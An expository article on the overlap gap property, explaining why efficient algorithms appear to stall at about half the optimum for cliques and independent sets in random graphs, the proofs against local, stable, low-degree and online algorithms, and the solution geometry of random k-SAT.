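# The overlap gap property: why random optimisation problems resist efficient algorithms, and how it relates to the continuity of Gibbs measures

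## Random optimisation problems and the distance between good solutions

Some random optimisation problems have the overlap gap property (OGP), which means that any two near-optimal solutions are either close together or far apart, never at an intermediate distance. Mathematicians and computer scientists use the property to explain, and partly to prove, why fast algorithms fail to reach the best solutions. The idea grew out of the physics of spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms interact with random signs. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) credits its discovery to two groups who studied random logical formulas in 2005 and 2006. Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan later used it to prove limits on what algorithms can do.

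Each problem discussed here is to maximise an objective H(x, R), as Gamarnik (2025) writes it in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, where x is a candidate solution and R is the random data, such as a graph, a formula or a table of interaction strengths. Each draw of R gives one instance of the problem. Physicists call H the Hamiltonian and its negative the energy, so they describe the best solution as a state of lowest energy.

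In a large random instance, the best possible value is usually close to a predictable number, OPT. ALG is the best value that known efficient algorithms reach. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. In many problems, ALG falls short of OPT by a margin that does not shrink as the instances grow.

### The largest clique in a random graph

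The random graph G(n, 1/2) has n vertices, and a separate fair coin flip for each pair determines whether an edge joins them. If the vertices are people and the edges are acquaintances, a clique is a group in which everybody knows everybody else. In the general notation, x is a set of vertices, R is the graph, and H(x, R) is the size of x if x is a clique and 0 otherwise.

A count gives the size of the largest clique. There are C(n, k) groups of k vertices. Each contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, and all of these must be edges, so the expected number of cliques of size k is

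E(k) = C(n, k) · 2^(−k(k−1)/2).

For large n, with k = α log₂ n, the logarithm of this number is approximately

log₂ E(k) ≈ (α − α²/2) · (log₂ n)².

The first bracket is positive for α below 2 and negative above it. The expected number of cliques therefore tends to zero above size 2 log₂ n. The probability that such a clique exists is at most the expected number, so with high probability (probability tending to 1 as n grows) there is none. Below 2 log₂ n the expected number is enormous, and a variance calculation shows that this average does not come only from a few exceptional graphs, so a typical graph contains such cliques. OPT is thus 2 log₂ n, up to lower-order terms. Those terms are noticeable at moderate sizes. For n = 1000, the formula gives about 17 cliques of size 15 and only 0.03 of size 16, while 2 log₂ 1000 is almost 20.

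In 1976 Richard Karp observed that a simple greedy method finds a clique of about half the optimal size in a random graph. The method picks any vertex, discards every vertex not connected to it, and repeats with those that remain until none are left. Each pick roughly halves the pool, so the pool runs out after about log₂ n picks, or about ten when n = 1000. Choosing the early vertices carefully hardly helps, because they leave a pool of nearly the same size whichever they are. *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* (Le, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) proves that with high probability every set of k vertices, for k up to just below log₂ n, has very nearly n/2^k common neighbours.

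Karp challenged his colleagues to find, in polynomial time, a clique of size (1 + ε) log₂ n for some fixed ε > 0. Nobody has done so in fifty years, and ALG remains log₂ n. The larger cliques are plentiful. A random graph with n = 1000 has on average about 26 million cliques of size 12, among about 2 × 10²⁷ groups of 12 vertices. The best earlier method for finding cliques larger than log₂ n took time n^((1/2) log₂ n), essentially by listing cliques. Le and colleagues reduced this to about n^((η²/2) log₂ n) for a clique of size (1 + η) log₂ n. For η = 0.1 the new exponent is one hundredth as large, but it still grows with n, so the method is not polynomial.

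### Why NP-hardness does not explain the gap

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a clique within a factor n^(1−ε) of the largest in every graph. (P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly.) This is a worst-case result, so the graphs on which a fast algorithm does badly may be rare and contrived. On G(n, 1/2) the greedy method comes within a factor of 2, far closer than the theorem allows for graphs in general. Worst-case theory therefore doesn't explain why cliques of about log₂ n vertices are easy to find in G(n, 1/2), or why significantly larger ones appear to be hard to find.

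For a few problems, such as computing the permanent of a matrix (a relative of the determinant) and finding shortest vectors in lattices, a fast algorithm for random instances would yield a fast algorithm for all instances. Gamarnik writes that it would be ideal to show the same for finding cliques of size 1.5 log₂ n, but he judges such a result to be beyond existing techniques.

An unconditional proof of hardness is even harder to obtain. Dhawan, Kızıldağ and Maitra (2025), in *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets*, point out that it would imply P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, some fast algorithm would find the largest clique in every graph, including random graphs. Researchers have settled for proving, without unproved assumptions, that whole classes of algorithms fail. For this they need some feature of a random instance that no algorithm in the class can get around.

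### Overlaps, and a gap among them

In many of these problems a solution is a string of n signs, each +1 or −1. The overlap of two solutions x and y is their normalised inner product,

q(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ)/n.

The overlap q of two strings x and y equals 1 if they are identical, 0 if they agree in half their positions, and −1 if they are opposite. Their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ, is d(x, y) = n(1 − q)/2, so a high overlap means a small distance. With n = 1000, an overlap of 0.9 means 50 differing positions. For two cliques of equal size, the number of shared vertices measures their overlap.

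The OGP has three parameters: a value level v, a lower distance ν₁ and a larger distance ν₂. An instance has the property if every two solutions x and y with H(x, R) ≥ v and H(y, R) ≥ v satisfy

d(x, y) ≤ ν₁ or d(x, y) ≥ ν₂.

A random problem has the OGP if its instances have it with high probability. The definition is interesting only when both close and distant pairs exist. Close pairs always exist, since one can take y = x, but one has to check that distant pairs do.

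Nadis (2022), in *Tackling hard computational problems*, uses the image of a mountain range with cloud covering everything below a fixed altitude. The ground still visible is the set of solutions above level v. The OGP holds when each peak is much narrower than the distances between peaks. Many separate peaks are not enough, because if one peak is wider than the space between two others, the distances between visible points can take every value and leave no gap.

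Cliques illustrate the definition with numbers, by an extension of the earlier count to pairs. Let two cliques of size α log₂ n share z log₂ n vertices. Together they have (2α − z) log₂ n vertices and, to leading order, (α² − z²/2)(log₂ n)² edges. The logarithm of the expected number of such pairs is therefore about

(2α − z − α² + z²/2) · (log₂ n)².

If α exceeds 1 + 1/√2, or about 1.707, the bracket is negative for all z between 1 − √(1 − 4α + 2α²) and 1 + √(1 − 4α + 2α²), and no pairs with such a z exist. At α = 1.72, two cliques share either fewer than 0.81 log₂ n vertices or more than 1.19 log₂ n. For α between 1 and 1.707, the count of pairs excludes no value of z, although no efficient algorithm reaches those sizes either. To cover smaller α, researchers exclude patterns among m solutions instead of two, a refinement called multi-OGP.

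### Typical solutions and all solutions

Physicists usually ask about typical solutions, and for that they use the Gibbs measure. This probability distribution gives each solution x the weight

e^(βH(x, R)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the weights sum to 1. The parameter β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 all solutions are equally likely. For larger β, a solution whose value is one unit higher is e^β times as likely, and as β grows (the temperature falls) the measure concentrates on near-optimal solutions. Montanari (2026), in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, adds a useful rule of thumb: in a large system, a draw from the Gibbs measure is much like a uniform draw from all solutions above a certain value, which depends on β. His argument is heuristic, though the claim holds in many models at most temperatures.

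Clustering, or shattering, concerns typical solutions. It holds when all but a tiny fraction of the solutions above a given level fall into many groups separated by distances proportional to n. The remaining few may lie anywhere, and may even connect the groups. The OGP rules out such connections. If a walk starts at a good solution x and moves through other good solutions in steps shorter than ν₂ − ν₁, its distance from x cannot cross the forbidden interval, so it stays within ν₁ of x however long it lasts.

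This difference matters because an algorithm can return an untypical solution. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) cites a conjecture that successful algorithms end up in dense regions of solutions so rare that the Gibbs measure assigns them almost no probability. Gamarnik gives the example of the symmetric binary perceptron, a model of a single neuron with binary weights. Its solutions are clustered however low the ratio of constraints to weights, yet algorithms solve it when that ratio is low enough. Clustering is therefore at most a hint of hardness, whereas a restriction on all pairs of good solutions also applies to the pairs that an algorithm produces.

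### Stable algorithms

An algorithm that maps an instance R to a solution A(R) is stable if a small change in R causes only a small change in A(R), with the algorithm's own random choices held fixed. The OGP is an obstacle to such algorithms because, as one instance gradually changes into an unrelated one, their output would have to pass through the forbidden distances. The full argument requires an ensemble OGP, which excludes the same distances between solutions of two different but correlated instances.

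Many standard methods are stable. A local rule makes a decision for each vertex of a sparse graph using only the vertices within a fixed number of steps, so removing one edge changes only a few decisions. Approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates numerical estimates for all the variables from one another, is stable when the number of rounds is fixed. A suitable form of gradient descent is also stable. Langevin dynamics follows the gradient of the objective with added random noise, and two runs on nearly identical instances drift apart at a rate that can be bounded. According to Gamarnik, the bound is good enough to show stability for running times proportional to n, and he leaves longer runs as an open problem.

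Low-degree polynomial algorithms form the broadest of these families. Such an algorithm computes each coordinate of its output as a polynomial of bounded degree in the entries of the instance, then rounds the results to permissible values. For example, in a graph, let A_ij be 1 if i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. The number of triangles through vertex j is the sum of A_ij A_jk A_ik over all pairs i, k, which is a polynomial of degree 3. In several of the main problems, these algorithms remain stable up to degrees of order n/log n. Some researchers suspect that no polynomial-time method does better on problems of this kind. If so, a proof that low-degree polynomials fail is strong evidence that the problem is hard.

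The greedy method for cliques, however, is not stable, because changing one edge can alter an early pick and therefore every later one. *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* (2025) proves this for the equivalent problem of finding a large group with no edges inside it. Dhawan and colleagues report a conjecture that polynomials of degree well below (log₂ n)² cannot reach even 0.9 log₂ n on G(n, 1/2), a size that the greedy method easily attains. A barrier that applies only to stable algorithms therefore does not cover greedy, the best method known for Karp's problem. *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* addresses this with a new version of the OGP for online algorithms, which take the vertices one at a time and decide on each at once. Greedy is optimal within a broad class of these algorithms. Some problems with an overlap gap are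 nevertheless easy, as *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) notes, so the gap by itself does not establish hardness.

### Three meanings of continuity

Stability is a kind of continuity in which an algorithm's output varies gradually with its input. "Continuity of Gibbs measures" is a separate idea and can mean three things. The first is that, for a fixed instance and temperature, the overlap of two independent samples has a distribution without gaps; in spin glasses the Parisi measure describes that distribution. The second is continuity in temperature, where a small change of β moves the measure only a little. The third is continuity in the instance, where a small change of R at fixed β moves the measure only a little. A natural measure of the change in the second and third cases is the transport distance, the least average distance that probability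 mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Each of these properties may hold without the others, and none is the same as the OGP. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a spin glass with a random interaction between every two spins, changing any fixed fraction of the interactions makes the new near-optimal solutions almost orthogonal to the old ones. A polynomial-time algorithm can nevertheless get arbitrarily close to OPT, provided that a widely believed conjecture about the Parisi measure holds.

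## Large independent sets in sparse random graphs

An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. In G(n, 1/2), finding a large independent set is equivalent to finding a large clique, because swapping edges and non-edges turns one problem into the other and leaves the distribution of the graph unchanged. The first proof that an overlap gap makes a class of algorithms fail concerned independent sets in a much sparser graph, G(n, d/n). Here an edge joins each pair of vertices with probability d/n, so a vertex has about d neighbours on average, however large n is. The results below hold for a large fixed d as n tends to infinity, and their leading constants become exact as d grows.

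The convenient unit of size is

Φ = (log d / d) · n,

where log is the natural logarithm. Alan Frieze proved in 1990 that the largest independent set has about 2Φ vertices. The greedy method examines the vertices one by one and accepts each vertex that has no neighbour among those already accepted. It finds about Φ. Once it has accepted k vertices, the next one has no neighbour among them with probability (1 − d/n)^k, or about e^(−dk/n). Adding up this slowing growth over all n vertices gives k = (n/d) log(1 + d), which is Φ to leading order.

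Unlucky choices cannot make greedy do much worse. It always ends with a maximal independent set, meaning that every other vertex has a neighbour in the set. Consider a candidate set of aΦ vertices with a below 1. On average, about n·d^(−a) other vertices have no neighbour in it, so the chance that there are none is about exp(−n·d^(−a)). There are about exp(a·n·(log d)²/d) candidates, which for large d is far too few to make up for that small chance. With high probability, every maximal independent set therefore has at least about Φ vertices. Greedy also finds half the optimum for induced matchings, which are sets of edges whose endpoints have no further edges among them. Dhawan, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2026) used this kind of count for that problem in *Half-Optimal Induced Matchings in Random Graphs*.

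### The conjecture about local algorithms

These local algorithms may also use randomness. Whether a vertex joins the set depends on the graph within a fixed distance r and on random labels attached to the vertices there. *Local Algorithms for Block Models with Side Information* (2015) illustrates this with a classical example in which every vertex gets a random number between 0 and 1. A vertex joins if its number is larger than those of all its neighbours, so two adjacent vertices never both join. A vertex with k neighbours joins with probability 1/(k + 1), so the set has only about n/d vertices.

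Rules that use larger neighbourhoods can reach Φ, essentially by imitating the greedy algorithm. One such rule gives each vertex one of Q colours at random and drops every vertex that has a neighbour of the same colour. It then goes through the colours in order, adding each remaining vertex that has no neighbour already in the set. Each decision depends on a chain of at most Q − 1 neighbours, so the rule is local, and for large Q it drops few vertices.

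Hatami, Lovász and Szegedy conjectured that local algorithms can do much better than this. They proposed that in random d-regular graphs, where every vertex has exactly d neighbours, local rules find independent sets arbitrarily close in size to the largest as r grows. The conjecture arose in the theory of graph limits, and some evidence supported it. Lyons and Nazarov, and later Csóka and Lippner, proved the corresponding statement for matchings (sets of edges that share no endpoints). In G(n, d/n) with d at most e ≈ 2.718, a local algorithm called belief propagation finds an independent set of nearly the largest size.

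Gamarnik and Sudan (2013) refuted the conjecture in *Limits of local algorithms over sparse random graphs*. They proved that for large d, a local algorithm reaches at most (1 + 1/√2)Φ ≈ 1.707Φ, which is a fraction 1/2 + 1/(2√2), or about 85%, of the optimum.

### Counting pairs of large independent sets

The proof starts from the expected number of pairs of independent sets that have aΦ vertices each and share xΦ of them. Together the two sets contain (2a − x)Φ vertices. Choosing a set of about Φ vertices from n can be done in roughly (n/Φ)^Φ ways, and log(n/Φ) is log d to leading order, so the number of ways to choose the pair is about

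exp[(2a − x) · Φ log d].

Both sets must be free of edges. Each contains about a²Φ²/2 pairs of vertices, and the x²Φ²/2 pairs in the shared part count only once, so (a² − x²/2)Φ² edges have to be absent. Each is absent with probability 1 − d/n. Since dΦ/n = log d, the probability that all of them are absent is about

exp[−(a² − x²/2) · Φ log d].

Multiplying the two expressions gives an expected number of pairs of about exp[f(x) · Φ log d], with

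f(x) = 2a − x − a² + x²/2.

This is the same bracket as for cliques in G(n, 1/2), with Φ in place of log₂ n. Its derivative in x is x − 1, so its minimum is at x = 1, where it equals 2a − a² − 1/2. When a exceeds 1 + 1/√2, this minimum is negative, so the expected number of pairs is exponentially small for x near 1, and with high probability no such pair exists. For a = 1.8, the bracket is f(x) = 0.36 − x + x²/2, which is negative between 1 − √0.28 ≈ 0.47 and 1 + √0.28 ≈ 1.53. For a = 1.5, it is 0.75 − x + x²/2, which never falls below 0.25.

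| Shared vertices, in units of Φ | f(x) for a = 1.8 | f(x) for a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.015 | 0.375 |
| 1 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | −0.015 | 0.375 |
| 1.8 | 0.18 | (impossible) |

Two independent sets of 1.8Φ vertices therefore share either fewer than about 0.47Φ vertices or more than about 1.53Φ. For sets of unequal sizes a₁Φ and a₂Φ, the bracket becomes (a₁ − a₁²/2) + (a₂ − a₂²/2) − x + x²/2. Since a − a²/2 decreases once a is above 1, making either set larger than 1.8Φ widens the gap.

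The column for a = 1.5 also shows how clustering differs from the OGP. The overlap x runs from 0 to a, so the minimum at x = 1 lies inside this range once a exceeds 1, which is half the optimum. Above that point, pairs with an intermediate overlap are much rarer than pairs with a low overlap, but they may still exist. At a = 1.5, the expected number of pairs that share Φ vertices is smaller than the number of nearly disjoint pairs by a factor of exp(0.5 Φ log d). Coja-Oghlan and Efthymiou proved that typical independent sets in G(n, d/n) are clustered above half the optimum. Their result allows rare exceptions, so Gamarnik and Sudan needed the OGP, which has a higher threshold of 1.707Φ.

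### Two runs of a local algorithm on one graph

Suppose a local algorithm finds independent sets of 1.8Φ vertices in random regular graphs, where the same gap holds. We run it twice on the same graph. For the second run, we keep each vertex's label with probability p and draw a new one otherwise.

If p = 1, the two outputs are identical and share 1.8Φ vertices. If p = 0, the labels in the two runs are independent. Almost every vertex of a random regular graph has the same surroundings up to distance r, a tree in which every vertex has d neighbours, so for almost every vertex, membership in one output is independent of membership in the other. The outputs then share about (1.8Φ/n)²·n = 3.24 (log d/d)·Φ vertices, or about 0.02Φ when d = 1000.

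As p goes from 1 to 0, the expected number of shared vertices changes continuously, so for some p it equals Φ. The actual number is close to the expected one because vertices far apart depend on different labels, so their random deviations largely cancel out. The algorithm would then produce two independent sets of 1.8Φ vertices that share about Φ vertices, but no such pair exists.

This argument keeps the graph fixed and varies only the algorithm's own random choices, so the OGP for a single graph is enough. It was the first result to derive a limit on algorithms directly from the geometry of the solutions. Gamarnik and Sudan believed that their bound exceeded half the optimum because of their method of proof, and that local algorithms cannot exceed Φ.

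### Resampling the graph edge by edge

Many algorithms use no random labels, so the argument for them has to vary the graph itself. Chen, Gamarnik, Panchenko and Rahman introduced this kind of interpolation between instances in 2019. Gamarnik and Aukosh Jagannath then realised that it works against any sufficiently stable algorithm.

The construction starts with a graph G₀ drawn from G(n, d/n) and a list of all N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs of vertices, in any order. At step t, the t-th pair is resampled independently, with probability d/n of an edge, to give the graph G_t. Each G_t has the same distribution as G₀. After N steps every pair has been resampled, so G_N is independent of G₀. Only about dn of the roughly n²/2 steps change the graph, because almost all pairs are non-edges both before and after their step.

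The proof next uses the ensemble OGP, applied to an independent set S of G₀ and an independent set S′ of G_t. The count for a single graph extends to this case almost unchanged. If two vertices belong to both S and S′, the edge between them must be absent from both graphs. When that edge has not been resampled by step t, it is the same in both graphs, so it only has to be absent once. When it has been resampled, it must be absent in two independent draws, which is less likely. The expected number of pairs (S, S′) is therefore no larger than in the single-graph case. Considering all N + 1 graphs multiplies the bound by about n²/2, which is too small a factor to offset the exponentially small probability.

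One also has to show that solutions at the two ends of the path are far apart. Fix an independent set S of 1.8Φ vertices in G₀ and suppose that an independent set of G_N contains bΦ of them. There are at most 2^(1.8Φ) ways to choose these vertices from S, and each choice has no internal edges in G_N with probability about exp(−(b²/2)·Φ log d). Because of the factor log d in this exponent, the number of choices times the probability is small for large d, even when b is small. So with high probability the sets at the two ends share almost no vertices.

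Suppose a stable algorithm, with its random choices held fixed, finds an independent set of at least 1.8Φ vertices in each of the graphs G₀, G₁, …, G_N. The number of vertices each output shares with the first starts at 1.8Φ or more and ends near zero, but the ensemble OGP excludes everything between about 0.47Φ and 1.53Φ. At some step the number must therefore fall by more than Φ, although the step changes at most one edge. A local algorithm cannot do this, since one edge influences only the vertices within distance r of it. The same argument rules out any algorithm whose output changes by less than the width of the gap at every step.

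The algorithm must also succeed on every graph along the path. It is enough for the failure probability on each graph to be well below 1/n², because the sum of these probabilities over the path is then small. An algorithm that fails on one graph in a hundred does not meet this condition.

### Lowering the limit with more than two sets

For sizes between Φ and 1.707Φ, counting pairs of independent sets does not rule out any overlap, so the argument fails. In 2017, Rahman and Virág considered many independent sets together and proved that local algorithms cannot find sets of these sizes.

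To see why more sets help, suppose that some independent sets of aΦ vertices are already in place. Add another, with bΦ new vertices and (a − b)Φ vertices taken from the earlier sets. The choice of the new vertices adds b to the bracket in the exponent. The choice of the old ones adds nothing to leading order, since they come from a pool only a constant factor larger than Φ. Yet the new vertices must have no edges to the old ones or among themselves, which subtracts b(a − b) + b²/2. The net contribution of the additional set is

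b − b(a − b) − b²/2 = −b · (a − 1 − b/2).

If a exceeds 1 and b is less than 2(a − 1), this is negative. Each further set then makes the whole collection rarer.

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a single set contributes a − a²/2 = 0.375, and each additional set subtracts 0.125. The total is 0.25 for two sets (the value in the table for x = 1), 0.125 for three, 0 for four and −0.125 for five. So for large d there are no five independent sets of 1.5Φ vertices in which each set after the first has 0.5Φ vertices outside all the earlier ones, but the same count does not rule out two, three or four. As a approaches 1, each additional set subtracts less, so the proof needs more sets. At a = 1 the contribution of an additional set is no longer negative for any b, so the method stops working exactly at the size that the greedy algorithm reaches.

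Rahman and Virág ruled out a symmetric pattern in which every two independent sets share the same number of vertices. A local algorithm can produce this pattern if it runs many times on one graph, with the labels of a randomly chosen group of vertices fixed across all runs and the other labels drawn afresh each time. Every two runs are related in the same way, so all pairs of outputs have the same expected overlap, and the actual overlaps are close to it. Changing the size of the group changes all the overlaps together.

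Stability alone does not give this control. A small change to the graph changes a stable algorithm's output only slightly, but the overlap between two distant outputs may vary from run to run, so many pairwise overlaps need not take a prescribed common value. Wein (2020), in *Optimal Low-Degree Hardness of Maximum Independent Set*, therefore ruled out a less symmetric pattern that a stable algorithm can be forced to produce. The pattern consists of K independent sets, each with at least (1 + ε)Φ vertices. Every set after the first has between (ε/4)Φ and (ε/2)Φ vertices outside the union of the earlier ones. The sets may come from different graphs on a resampling path that goes through the list of vertex pairs several times.

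The forbidden pattern consists of outputs chosen along this path. S₁ is the first output, and S₂ is the first later output with at least (ε/4)Φ vertices outside S₁. If no step moves the output by more than (ε/4)Φ vertices, S₂ has at most (ε/2)Φ new vertices. S₃ is the first later output with at least (ε/4)Φ vertices outside both S₁ and S₂, and so on. Each new set appears within one further pass through the list, because by then the graph is independent of all the earlier sets, and a large independent set in it shares few vertices with them. The pattern is therefore complete after at most K − 1 passes. In Wein's calculation, the first set contributes at most 1/2 to the bracket and each later one subtracts at least ε²/8, so K = 1 + 5/ε² sets suffice, which is 501 sets for ε = 0.1.

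### Low-degree polynomials

Wein used this pattern to find the exact limit of low-degree polynomial algorithms. Each vertex has one polynomial of degree at most D. The vertex is in the set if the polynomial's value is at least 1, and out if it is at most 1/2. Values in between count as errors, as do chosen vertices with a chosen neighbour. The algorithm may make a few errors, but it fails if it makes too many. Because the two thresholds are 1/2 apart, a vertex can enter or leave the set without an error only if its value changes by at least 1/2, so a small change in the values cannot move many vertices.

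The polynomials are stable only in a limited sense. A step is bad if it changes their values by more than a small fraction of their typical size. The bound on the degree limits how many pairs of vertices the values can be sensitive to, and one pass through the list includes on average at most a constant times D bad steps. This constant can be in the thousands, so a typical pass may not avoid them all. Wein proved that the whole path avoids them with probability at least roughly n^(−CD), for some constant C. This probability may be very small, but it is larger than the probability that the forbidden pattern exists, which is about e^(−cn), provided that D is below a constant times n/log n. If the algorithm's failure probability is also small enough, there is a positive chance that no bad step occurs, the algorithm succeeds throughout and no forbidden pattern exists. These three events cannot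 all occur together, so no such algorithm exists.

For any ε > 0 and large enough d, polynomials of degree up to order n/log n therefore cannot find independent sets of (1 + ε)Φ vertices with a failure probability below about n^(−C′D), where C′ is another constant. Polynomials of constant degree can find sets of (1 − ε)Φ vertices with a failure probability of at most exp(−cn^(1/3)), which is well within the range the theorem covers. Gamarnik, Jagannath and Wein had earlier used the ensemble OGP for pairs to prove a limit of 1.707Φ for low-degree polynomials. The main weakness of the sharper theorem is its condition on the failure probability. Wein regards this condition as a technical artefact, but the theorem leaves open whether a low-degree algorithm could exceed half the optimum on, say, 90% of graphs.

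Nearly the same proof applies to G(n, 1/2), for degrees up to a constant times (log n)². It shows that low-degree polynomials cannot find independent sets larger than log₂ n, but nobody has found polynomials that reach log₂ n. In 2020 Wein expected such polynomials to exist, perhaps with degree of order log n. But the more recent conjecture is that low degrees do not suffice even for 0.9 log₂ n. If it is correct, low-degree polynomials are a poor model of efficient algorithms on dense graphs. They are a good model in some spin glasses, but the proof there needs an even more complex pattern, a branching OGP.

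### Online algorithms

Greedy is unstable on dense graphs, so Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Warnke looked for a limit on online algorithms that does not rely on stability. The algorithms they considered can choose the order of the vertices as they run and have unlimited computation time. At each new vertex, however, they are given only its neighbours among the vertices already examined, and they cannot revise a decision later. *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* proves that no such algorithm beats greedy by a fixed factor 1 + ε with high probability, for edge probabilities from d/n to almost 1. The proof uses correlated graphs that change as the algorithm progresses.

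Dhawan and colleagues found a much simpler proof for induced matchings that uses a single graph. The same idea works for independent sets, for example in G(n, 1/2) with n = 2²⁰, or about a million vertices. Greedy finds about log₂ n = 20 vertices, while a count like the one for cliques indicates that sets of 33 exist. An online algorithm that is to find 24 must, after accepting 18, still accept six vertices that it has not yet examined, with no edges to the 18 or among themselves. That requires 6 × 18 + 15 = 123 absent edges. The algorithm has seen none of these pairs, so any particular six vertices meet the requirement with probability 2^(−123). There are fewer than n⁶/720 = 2¹²⁰/720 ways to choose the six, so the algorithm succeeds with probability at most 1/(8 × 720), or 1 in 5,760, however long it computes.

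This short proof relies on the algorithm knowing nothing about vertices it has not examined. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Warnke relax this condition by letting the algorithm also query a limited number of exceptional pairs ahead of time. For constant edge probabilities, they show that this limit is close to the best possible by constructing an online algorithm that makes slightly more of these queries and beats half the optimum.

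The online theorem therefore depends on limited information and early commitment, not on limited computing power. Feige, Gamarnik, Neeman, Rácz and Tetali showed how much the commitment matters by studying algorithms that check individual pairs of vertices for an edge and choose their set only at the end. With unlimited computing time, such an algorithm can beat log₂ n by a constant factor in G(n, 1/2) using a number of checks proportional to n, although there are about n²/2 pairs. An ordinary polynomial-time algorithm sees the whole graph and can revise its choices, so the online theorem does not apply to it. If the algorithm is also unstable, the interpolation argument does not apply either.

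The factor of two also appears when a condition is added to an easy problem. A polynomial-time algorithm finds the largest matching in any graph, but Dhawan and colleagues proved that online and low-degree algorithms reach only half the optimum for induced matchings in random graphs. The largest induced matching in G(n, d/n) has about Φ edges, so its endpoints form two independent sets of about Φ vertices each. An independent set of that size is easy to find, but if it is typical, only about Φ vertices have exactly one neighbour in it. Nearly all of these vertices would have to form the other side of the matching, but they have on average about log d neighbours among themselves, so an independent set can contain only a small fraction of them. This heuristic calculation suggests that the largest induced matchings consist of atypical independent sets.

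### Half the optimum in 2026

No known polynomial-time algorithm beats half the optimum in the limit of large d. Dhawan and colleagues described Karp's question as still open in October 2026, both for G(n, 1/2) and for sparse graphs. That month OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, which solved 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection dated 7 October, lists the results in theoretical computer science and combinatorics, none of which is an algorithm for independent sets in random graphs. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that the model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given and that none of the results brings an answer to P versus NP closer. An unconditional proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat half the optimum therefore also remains out of reach.

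Experiments on graphs of practical size are less clear-cut. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that KaMIS, a conventional solver, performs strongly on sparse random graphs with up to about a million vertices. It concludes that the conjecture of a barrier at the onset of clustering is either false or does not apply at such sizes. The second explanation is plausible, because the ratio between the largest independent set and the one greedy finds approaches two very slowly as d grows. For n = 1,000,000 and d = 1000, the formula 2Φ puts the largest independent set at about 13,800 vertices. With lower-order terms included, however, the expected number of independent sets of a given size falls below 1 at about 11,000 vertices. Greedy finds about 6,900, which is 63% of that bound. Even at d = 1,000,000, with a much larger n, greedy would reach 59% of the corresponding bound.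 The theorems concern sets of (1 + ε)Φ vertices for d above some value that depends on ε, so a solver that finds an independent set of 8,000 vertices at d = 1000 does not contradict them.

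## Random satisfiability formulas

For independent sets, the best known algorithms fall short of the optimum by a factor of two. For random satisfiability formulas, the gap between what exists and what algorithms find grows without limit as the clauses get longer. A formula has n Boolean variables x₁, …, xₙ, each true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins k literals with OR, and a k-SAT formula joins m clauses with AND. Gamarnik gives an example with k = 3:

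(x₃ ∨ ¬x₇ ∨ ¬x₈) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₇) ∧ (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₇ ∨ ¬x₉).

Setting x₂ to false, x₃ to true and x₉ to false satisfies all three clauses, whatever the other variables are. In random k-SAT, each of the km literals is drawn independently and uniformly from the 2n possible literals. The ratio α = m/n is the clause density. In the general notation, R is the formula and H(x, R) is the number of clauses that the assignment x satisfies, so a solution is an assignment with H(x, R) = m.

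### Where solutions exist and where algorithms find them

An assignment violates a clause only if all k literals are false, which has probability 2^(−k). The expected number of solutions is therefore

2ⁿ · (1 − 2^(−k))^m ≈ exp[n · (log 2 − α/2^k)].

This number changes from exponentially large to exponentially small at α = 2^k log 2, so above that density a random formula has no solution with high probability. The true threshold is slightly lower. Ding, Sly and Sun determined it exactly for large k in 2015, and it equals 2^k log 2 − (1 + log 2)/2 up to a term that vanishes as k grows.

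The best polynomial-time algorithm with a guarantee is proven to work only up to a much lower density. Coja-Oghlan (2009), in *A Better Algorithm for Random k-SAT*, showed that an algorithm called Fix finds a solution with high probability up to density (1 − ε_k)·2^k (log k)/k, where ε_k tends to 0 as k grows. Earlier algorithms had guarantees only up to a constant times 2^k/k, and the best constant was 1.817. Most of them set the variables one at a time and almost never revised a choice.

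Fix starts by making every variable true, which violates about m/2^k clauses. It then repairs each of these clauses by flipping, where possible, a variable whose change violates no other clause. A rough calculation shows why this works up to a density of about 2^k (log k)/k. Call a variable free if it is not the only true literal in any clause. On average, a variable is the only true literal in αk/2^k clauses. At density α = c·2^k (log k)/k this average is c log k, so the variable is free with probability about e^(−c log k) = k^(−c). About k^(1−c) of the k variables in a violated clause are therefore free, a number that grows with k if c is below 1 and shrinks to zero if c is above 1.

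For k = 10, the two formulas give densities of about 710 for the existence of solutions and 236 for Fix. These values are not exact, because the formulas are asymptotic and Coja-Oghlan did not compute ε_k for small k. At k = 3 the formulas give 5.5 and 2.9, whereas physicists place the satisfiability threshold at about 4.27. Experiments suggest that Survey Propagation, a message-passing heuristic, finds solutions of random 3-SAT up to density 4.2, so there is hardly any gap at k = 3 between where solutions exist and where an algorithm finds them. Coja-Oghlan expects the large-k picture to apply from about k = 10.

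### Clusters and frozen variables

Physicists used spin-glass methods to predict how the set of solutions changes as the density increases. At low density, nearly all solutions form one large cluster. At the clustering threshold, this cluster breaks up into exponentially many smaller clusters, each containing an exponentially small share of the solutions. As the density increases further, a few clusters come to contain most of the solutions, and eventually no solutions exist.

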